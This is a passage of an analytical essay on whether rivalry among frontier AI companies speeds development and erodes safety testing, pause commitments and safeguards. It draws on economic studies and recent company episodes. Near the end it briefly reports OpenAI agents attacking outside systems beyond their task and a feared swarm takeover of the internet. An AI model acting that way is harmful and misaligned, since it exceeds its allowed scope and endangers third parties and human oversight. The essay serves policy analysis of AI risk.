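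Machokoto and colleagues found a different result among 4,545 American firms from many industries between 1968 and 2018. Firms' innovation followed that of their peers, more closely where competition was tougher. But some firms seemed to be copying others they thought were better informed, which is a different motive from fear of losing to them.

Frontier companies resemble the drug companies in that they learn from one another's discoveries and can still sell a product after coming second. Their total spending may also be slow to respond to rivals, because they sign compute contracts years ahead. They are more likely to react by changing how they use their chips and when they release their models. Unlike a drug company, though, an AI company can lose customers to a rival's new product within weeks.

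### Leaders and followers in disk drives

The disk drive industry is a closer match to AI. Makers brought out better products every few years, buyers could easily measure the improvement, and patents gave little protection. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) compared makers from 1971 to 1988 by how much data their best drives could store per unit of area.

Drive makers whose best product had between 25% and 74% of the density of the industry's densest drive innovated most. They were more likely than the leader to introduce a denser drive, made larger improvements, and took less time between them. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use. Rivalry should matter less in those cases, so this supports Lerner's view that the firms were reacting to one another.

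Gilbert's simpler explanation is that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. This could also explain why, in the ratings of AI models described earlier, developers that trailed further behind improved more. Distillation makes catching up even easier.

If followers do try harder, no company is likely to get far enough ahead to have spare time and money for safety. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this possibility, and a reply added that companies far behind tend to give up. Lerner's result therefore fits a close race among a few leaders better than one that includes every developer.

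Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, separated two motives that Lerner could not, by studying the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Established makers had reason to wait because new drives would cannibalise sales of their existing ones (Arrow's replacement effect), but they also had reason to hurry because moving early could discourage rivals from entering (preemption).

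Igami fitted a model of the industry to data on prices, sales and firms' decisions to enter, adopt the new drives or leave. He then reran the model, removing one motive at a time. Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established makers and newcomers, even though established makers could adopt the new technology more cheaply.

In an earlier draft, Igami (2013), the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points higher over the early years than the share of established makers. The gap widened to 16.5 points when the simulated firms ignored their influence on rivals and so had no motive to preempt them. Rivalry therefore made established makers adopt sooner, but not by enough to overcome their reluctance.

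The rush was also brief. In the draft's estimates, an established maker's chance of adopting the new drives in a given year rose to 37% as the market was about to take off in 1988. It then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already selling them and another seller would have earned too little.

The risk that a new model will take sales from a company's existing one should restrain AI companies less, because rivals soon match their models anyway. A company has little reason to protect a product that will be out of date within the year, so it keeps more of its incentive to hurry.

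### When competition is tougher

The overall intensity of competition may matter as well as what any one rival does. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) covers 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measures competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often.

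Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The main estimates put the peak at an average profit margin of about 5%, after subtracting the cost of capital. By these estimates, an industry would produce about 36% less innovation at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 31% less at a margin of 1%.

Successful innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so Aghion and colleagues also used events that changed competition for other reasons, including privatisations, the European single market and decisions by the British competition authority. They found a curve of much the same shape.

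One explanation is that the effect of competition depends on how far apart the companies are. Suppose a company earns 10 when it leads and nothing when it trails, while two level companies earn 4 each if competition is mild and 1 each if it is fierce. Fierce competition then raises the gain from pulling ahead of a level rival from 6 to 9, but cuts the gain from catching up with a leader from 4 to 1. Level companies therefore try harder, while trailing companies try less. As competition gets tougher, more industries come to consist of a leader and a follower, so the lost effort from trailing companies eventually outweighs the extra effort from level ones.

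Aghion and three other economists tested how competition affects investment in innovation in laboratory experiments published in 2018. Participants paid for a chance to move up one technological step at a time, and the experimenters varied how much two players earned when they were on the same step. When those earnings were lower, tied players invested more in getting ahead. Players who were behind responded by investing less, especially when the game was short.

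The evidence for the curve is weaker outside the laboratory. Gilbert describes a 1985 American study that found a similar curve using the market share of the four largest firms, but most of it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much opportunity each technology offered and how easily firms could profit from their inventions. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied disk drives again, as about a dozen makers merged into three, and found that the relationship between competition and innovation had a plateau instead of a peak.

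The leading AI companies are close in capability, so on this theory tougher competition should make them try harder. But their profit margins don't show where they are on the curve. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, mainly because it is investing in future models. Its losses would put it beyond perfect competition on the scale Aghion and colleagues used, even if it had no competitors.

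### Scientists who hurry and check less

Scientists also compete to be first, and in structural biology researchers can measure how competition affects the work. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which records how long each project took and how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined 20,434 protein structures. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite the result. They then compared a project at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with one at the 10th.

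The more promising project was 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than the less promising one. Scientists finished it over two months sooner, in a field where the median project took about a year, but its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would make an average structure worse than about three-quarters of structures.

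Hill and Stein tested whether the quality of work fell on promising projects because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map a wide variety of proteins, not to publish first. If difficulty were the cause, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as much as other scientists', but it fell less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. When scientists thought it was very competitive, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

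The reward for coming first in science can be modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that a team that lost a race to publish first was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work, although winners received more attention. People may therefore hurry even without a winner-take-all prize.

A laboratory experiment published by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex in 2019 had a similar result. Players uncovered coloured tiles before guessing which colour was more common. Those who could lose the reward to a faster competitor uncovered fewer tiles and guessed wrong more often. In the AI race game described earlier, people also took more risks when they feared falling behind.

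The biologists could not see how far other teams had got, so they reacted to the rivals they expected. AI companies are in much the same position between releases. But a biologist who deposits a poor structure usually needs a new experiment to improve it, while an AI company can correct some of a model's faults after release. Hurrying is therefore less risky for the company, unless it causes a fault that the company can't undo.

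### Four reactions by AI companies

The best evidence on frontier companies comes from individual episodes, though in each it is hard to tell what a company changed in response to rivals from what it would have done anyway.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved staff from research and other departments to work on AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

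Google had the technology behind Bard before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bard used a version of LaMDA, a model that Google had demonstrated in May 2021 and had let some users try in 2022. In December 2022, Google executives told staff that a chatbot making things up would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed what Google was willing to release more than what it could build. In April 2023, however, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, to speed up its work, which also affected how it built later models.

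OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek was smaller than it looked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competitor "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so it arrived on schedule.

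In early February, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1. American companies' spending plans mostly predated R1. Microsoft, for instance, had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and it kept to that plan.

OpenAI's "code red" shows that competition can lead a company to put off other products to improve its main one. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to strong reviews. On 1 December, according to The Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. He said the company would postpone work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a daily briefing for each user.

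OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, though The Verge had reported that it was originally due later that month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the company had been working on it for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its release that week. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company can't train a frontier model from scratch in ten days but can release one earlier than planned.

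OpenAI clearly changed how it used its staff. It put off advertising, a new source of income, to protect its existing user base, as a company afraid of losing customers would. The delay was short, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026. The memo also focused mainly on improving the product rather than making the model more capable, so a company can react strongly to a rival without advancing the frontier much.

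The Chinese company Moonshot AI set off a similar sequence in 2026 with its Kimi K3 model. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 at the top of a widely used index of model capability, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and other models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions speculation that American companies hold trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. The timing of these releases is consistent with that speculation, but no public evidence confirms it.

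Moonshot also stopped accepting new subscribers for a while because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. Rivals with more chips could therefore keep some customers even without a better model, which gave them less reason to rush.

If companies do keep models in reserve, a quick reply to a rival is weak evidence of how fast research is moving. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and plans to release it in June. If a rival's launch leads it to release the model in April, the public gets the model two months early, but the company's research is no further along. The next model arrives sooner only if the company also moves people or chips to it, or if revenue from the early release pays for more of both.

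### Companies that move together without reacting

Several companies can easily release models in the same week by chance, without reacting to each other. Suppose a company's rivals make 24 important releases a year between them, at random times. At least one will come in the seven days after the company's own launch 37% of the time, and two or more will do so 8% of the time. People remember a launch better when a rival's release soon follows it, so these clusters seem more common than they are.

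A statistical study could compare the timing of releases with what chance would produce. Nobody appears to have published one for frontier companies, although some of the data exist. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 by other developers. It uses the dates to show that stocks more exposed to AI outperformed less exposed ones around the frontier releases. This finding is about investors, so it does not show how rivals respond.

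*Racing to Release* (2026) studies the release timing of models that developers adapt from an existing open model and share on the website Hugging Face. Adapted models that came out later received fewer likes from other users, and models also tended to receive fewer when many similar ones were competing for attention. This suggests that developers have a reason to hurry, although users may simply lose interest as the base model ages. The paper doesn't show that any developer changed the timing of a release because of a rival, and getting fewer likes does far less harm than losing business customers.

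Even if frontier releases did cluster more than chance would predict, common causes could explain it. AI companies buy many of their chips from the same supplier, read the same papers and hire from one another. If a new generation of chips lets two companies train a much larger model, and each needs eight months to do it, they will release at about the same time even if neither knows the other exists.

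The order in which companies release models doesn't show whether they are responding to each other. If company A always receives new chips two months before company B, B's models will always follow A's by two months. To an outsider, B would seem to be responding to A each time.

Cockburn and Henderson dealt with this by identifying each year's 100 most cited life sciences papers and treating them as events that might prompt every company to start work. A study of AI could do the same with influential papers and deliveries of new chips. This would be harder than in drug research because AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and researchers who change employers can take ideas with them without leaving a public record.

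Controlling for causes that affect all companies can also remove some of the effect of rivalry. When new chips arrive, a company may order more than it otherwise would because it expects its rivals to order them too. A study that attributed the whole increase to the chips would miss the part caused by rivalry.

Researchers can also miss a race because companies may already have adjusted to one another before the records begin, a point Gilbert raises about the drug study. If two AI companies are both using every chip and engineer they can get, neither can speed up when the other does. A researcher would see no reaction, although both companies might slow down if the rivalry ended.

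Internal documents help establish companies' motives. Altman's memo shows that OpenAI moved staff because of competition, which release dates alone could not prove. But the memo can't show how fast OpenAI would have worked without rivals.

An event that slowed only one company would be a better test. Suppose a data centre fire took a third of one frontier company's compute offline for six months, and its rivals knew about it. The fire would not make the rivals' research any harder or easier. If they then postponed releases or spent longer on testing, they must have been hurrying because of that company. If they carried on as before, either they were following their own plans or they were more worried about a different company.

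## Whether competition weakens safety work

Without an event that slows only one company, the best evidence comes from cases where caution delays a company or reduces its sales. Suppose a month of extra testing has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault that would otherwise cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. The testing is worth $0.5 billion to the company and $2.5 billion to society, including the company. If releasing a month later costs the company only $0.2 billion in delayed sales, it runs the test. If the delay also lets a rival take $1 billion of business, the company skips the test, even though its managers think the fault is just as likely.

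Competition is only one possible reason for a company to test less or weaken a safety promise. The company may have found a quicker test or decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought. A government may also have changed its requirements.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its new models for dangers. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper said testers had less time and fewer resources, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new schedule "reckless".

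OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, published four days after the story. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It said experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

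This explanation is partly convincing, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, while many later releases were smaller updates that needed less testing. But automation can't speed up every test. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that releases a model every few months can't wait for these results before each release.

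Better tools also don't explain whether a company uses the time it saves to run more tests or to release the model sooner. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind can test for six months and still launch six months ahead, but if the rival is four months behind, the same testing would make it launch two months after the rival. OpenAI's nearest rivals were much closer in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4, so competition probably explains some of the change, though how much can't be determined from the reports.

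Less frequent testing isn't always worse. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and its staff had found that the shorter interval made them favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

Companies have also released models before publishing the safety reports that outsiders need to judge those models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Writing a report costs little compared with training a model, so these delays may reflect low priority as much as competitive pressure.

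### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's new *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area of risk if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

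Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had done so. The contrast overstates the change, because the earlier "medium" limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" and "Critical" in the new framework describe what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with High capability.

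A rival's weaker safeguards can give a firm a reason to loosen its own. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. Attackers can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards now prevent little harm. OpenAI could argue for lowering them to 60%, which would please honest users whose requests the stricter system blocks by mistake.

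If four other companies reasoned the same way, attackers would have six weakly protected models to choose from. Each company's change might add almost nothing to the risk, but fixing the first model would no longer solve the problem. The requirement to keep standards above the rival's prevents a downward spiral among companies that all follow such a rule, but it still lets them move towards the standards of a company that doesn't.

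In the same update, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework, a change it didn't link to competitors. It said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and that it would handle the problem through rules on how people use its products. The change reflected a different view of the risk, but it also removed one possible obstacle to a release.

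Anthropic reserved a similar right to respond to rivals before OpenAI did. In 2023, it would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

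### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included protection against theft of a model and against its use to make chemical or biological weapons. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

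Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Required safeguards aren't ready** | Use temporary measures, withdraw the model if they are inadequate, and pause training of models at least as capable until security is ready | No general duty to pause |
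| **A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards** | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the danger | Stronger safeguards are recommendations for the industry |
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model** | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| **All rivals with such models have strong safeguards** | No special rule | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |

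In February, "highly capable" meant able to fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The third row resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Because rivals now catch up within months, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The last row describes a company in a coordination game. Following that row's rule requires good information about rivals' safeguards, which Anthropic expects to lack in many cases.

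Anthropic later softened the change slightly. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy didn't cover. But rivals can't rely on a company to pause if it is free to decide against it.

Anthropic gave up promises about more dangerous models it had not yet built, but Williams and Freund stress that it didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. If the company relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make it easier for outsiders to see when Anthropic appeals to competition, although the company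 still writes the reports and requires outside review only in some cases.

### How much competition explains

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the new policy. It described a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. It said this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

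Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the revision was mainly about design flaws in the old policy, and that he had pushed for it for about a year. The old policy set goals by asking what would make AI safe, without asking whether one company could achieve them. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next danger thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or limiting sales severely enough to have a similar effect.

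Karnofsky also describes how the promise affected Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but his account shows how a strict promise can weaken safety work by giving the people who measure a danger a reason to underestimate it.

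These design flaws are hard to separate from competition. A company without rivals would also lose income during a pause, but it could return to the same customers afterwards. Karnofsky says that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if the rest of the industry did the same, but he believes some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He concludes that the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but a rival in the first payoff table would also race if the other company held back. The answer depends on whether the rival would prefer both companies stopping, which his observation doesn't settle.

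Anthropic's other two reasons depend less on rivals. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The second was that it found the American government more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules. The ambiguity explains why Anthropic redesigned its tests and reports. Neither reason explains very well why it dropped the promise to pause, since uncertainty about a danger could equally be a reason to wait.

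The AI research thresholds illustrate the difficulty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

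Anthropic then revised the higher threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if other factors keep the overall pace of AI progress steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had found this hard to define. The explanation is believable, but a company will have trouble persuading others that a threshold restrains it if it changes the threshold as its models get close.

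Anthropic was also in a dispute with the American government that February. It had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. The dispute concerned how customers could use existing models, and Karnofsky had started pushing for the revision of the safety policy long before, so the new policy does not appear to have been a concession to the government.

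The Wall Street Journal attributed the change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says this oversimplifies the story but "doesn't seem wrong". Competition was probably the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because nearly every argument against pausing alone depends on what other companies would do meanwhile.

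It is less clear how much the promise was worth. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let it respond to less careful rivals. They prefer an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. But they also think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking it would have attracted public criticism and perhaps new regulation. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports.

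### Precautions that companies paid for

Competition has not stopped companies from taking expensive precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model without being certain that the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of weapons work. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had found that a version of these classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer requests and caused the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

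The work affected much of the company. Engineers had to build the filters into products, and other staff handled complaints and customers' requests for exemptions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to misuse without a policy requiring it, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic says it met the standard at "reasonable costs".

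That same month, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the model's parameters. The company argued that theft by a few employees mattered less than misuse by large numbers of users. Karnofsky adds that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic would have had more time if it had been willing to release the model later, so here too the schedule limited the precautions, even if the narrower standard was reasonable.

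Companies publish little about how much they spend on safety. In its plans, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees, which would be 100 to 200 people at a company of 2,000. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very powerful AI. The leaders of the team doing this research left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for compute. Competition should put the most pressure on this part of safety work, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers or train new models.

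Anthropic also accepted a commercial loss in its dispute with the military. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could do lasting harm to its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so it could afford to refuse. A company with slower sales might have found refusing much harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that same February that Amodei admitted his company struggled to balance safety with profits.

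### Models that companies held back

Anthropic gave up possible sales more directly when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems. Anthropic has also limited access to the model's successors.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up, and the loss may have been smaller than it seems. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running an older model and would earn $14 running the restricted one. A company with no spare chips loses $4 an hour per chip by holding back the restricted model, because each chip still earns $10 running the older one. Anthropic was paying high prices for extra compute later that year, so it probably had few chips to spare. A company that sells a version with the dangerous abilities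 blocked would lose even less.

The restriction is still good evidence that a frontier company will sometimes choose caution over wider sales. Anthropic appeared to be ahead of its rivals in this ability in April, so it had less to lose by waiting. That lead doesn't explain as well why it kept limiting access while OpenAI was catching up. But Anthropic restricted who could use a finished model and kept building stronger ones, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would pause development.

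Earlier decisions to withhold models had different commercial results. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of harm. The company had no commercial product at the time, so it lost almost nothing. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to speed up competition. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March.

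Nobody can know whether Claude would have become the leading assistant if Anthropic had launched it first. ChatGPT still draws far more visits than Claude, so the delay may have lost Anthropic many consumers. Even so, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in total revenue by selling mainly to businesses. The delay also didn't prevent the race, since OpenAI released its own chatbot anyway.

### What outside grades can show

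These cases are few, and companies choose which ones to publicise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes a wider comparison, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety policies and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded each company.

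| | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | D+ | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | D+ | C |
| **xAI** | D− | D |
| **Meta** | F | D |

All five grades rose during a year of intense competition, which seems to contradict the idea that rivalry weakens safety work, but the grades aren't strictly comparable because the Institute changed its indicators and graders between editions. The method also rewards companies for publishing documents, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing work it was already doing. No company received better than a D in 2025 in the area covering plans to control AI that is at least as capable as people.

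The index gave its best grades to three of the companies nearest the frontier. This may be because leaders have more time and money for safety, as in the racing models, or because their business customers demand more of it. Governments and journalists also watch them more closely. The index can't separate these causes, and its December 2025 grades predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

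## Whether companies can agree to slow down

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026. In the following months, it and its main rivals said repeatedly that they would like to slow down together. If competition leaves companies no choice, they will probably talk about restraint but keep going until someone forces them to stop. If they keep going only because they doubt that their rivals would slow down too, each will probably slow down as it sees evidence that the others will. If they talk about slowing down mainly to win goodwill or escape competition, they are likely to avoid expensive steps, or ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves.

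### What the companies offered

Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic made a similar offer in June in *When AI builds itself*, writing "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier stopped and it could verify that they had. It would not pause first, because a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead. Quartz reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

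In July, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind. Senior people at four rival companies therefore agreed on the problem, but the statement did not commit them to slowing down if the tools were developed.

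Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down because AI was rapidly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

An accident at one company can change what all of them want. In the example at the start, raising the chance of disaster from one in four to one in two turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

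Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

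Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Such endorsements commit a company to very little when the next step depends on the government.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

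### What they did

Anthropic limited its offer in the prospectus it filed in October. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators, but will do the rest of what it offered only if the whole industry does too.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the one agreement that all the leading American companies have signed, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Each promised controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it leaves open the possibility that these steps might later become law.

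Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose how much compute to spend on capability research and gains as much as before from speeding up. Better audits could even make companies go faster. In Gan's main case, audits that made safety research a quarter more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. But because the danger was lower, companies would raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

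In Gan's model, though, companies choose their speed only once, so it leaves out how audits might build trust. If an auditor could assure OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping a promise to go slowly, OpenAI might be more willing to go slowly too. But the Accord contains no promise about speed for an auditor to check, and it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

Anthropic did slow down once without waiting for its rivals. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that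 Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay looks a lot like the pause that the company had stopped promising in February.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model implies a smaller disadvantage. If one of three level companies falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to 31%. That estimate depends on how much a head start helps, which Gan inferred from an assumption. A company with a three-month lead would still lose half of it in a six-week delay.

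Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The effect is probably small. Suppose a company trains such a model every 120 days, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Using the old model for the first 14 days would reduce the company's research over the 120 days by about 4%. Amodei presents the wait as a first step towards a speed limit. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

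No other frontier company appears to have announced a similar delay by early December, and none appears to have announced a cut in its research compute.

### A limit based on predicting text

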